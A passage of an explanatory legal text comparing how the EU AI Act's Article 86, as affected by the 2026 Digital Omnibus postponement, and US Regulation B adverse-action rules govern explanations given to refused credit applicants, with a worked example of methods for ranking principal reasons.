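Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, because the postponement of the main rules for high-risk systems does not cover it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide for businesses, also gives 2 August 2026 as the date for the remaining provisions that the Omnibus did not postpone.

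In practice, the right may do little for loan applicants before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed and a bank could argue that its system is not yet high-risk. The Omnibus also confirms that the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that introduces a credit model in 2026 and doesn't significantly change its design might therefore stay outside Article 86 even after 2027. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design of their systems stays the same. It is uncertain how courts will read these provisions together.

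The individual again receives only an explanation, but public bodies can get more. Those that enforce equality law can request documents that organisations create or keep under the Act. They make these requests through the national market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the organisation if necessary. The European Commission's AI Office can order access to the systems it supervises and require operators to retain relevant data and documents, though a national authority would normally supervise a bank's own credit model.

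Such a retention order could preserve only the discarded runs that the company still had. The Act's logging rules, which are among the postponed provisions, concern events in the operation of the high-risk system. They do not expressly require a bank to log every run of a separate explanation program.

### Adverse-action notices in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The lender must send the applicant an adverse-action notice that either states the specific principal reasons or tells her that she can request them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. The official commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

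The commentary comes closer than the EU rules to forbidding what Bob did. When a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons it gives must be factors the system scored, and it may not leave out any principal reason. If gender was a principal reason for refusing Alice, omitting it would break this rule no matter how many explanations Bob had generated. Scoring applicants by sex is also illegal in itself.

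Lenders still have some choice over which reasons count as principal. The commentary accepts several methods. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, and another uses the average among all applicants. Suppose an applicant scored 20 points for income and 10 for years of work. Those who only just passed averaged 35 and 30, so under the first method her largest shortfall was in years of work, at 20 points compared with 15 for income. If all applicants averaged 45 and 32, the second method would put income first, at 25 points compared with 22. A lender that lists four reasons would mention both, but the choice of method could determine which factor comes fourth and which is left out.

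The applicant sees only the reasons. Bank examiners can inspect the lender's records, and if she sues, the Act allows her to seek the lender's credit-granting standards in discovery. For consumer loans, the lender generally has to keep the application, the information used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons for 25 months. Regulation B does not specifically require the lender to keep reasons it generated but decided not to send.
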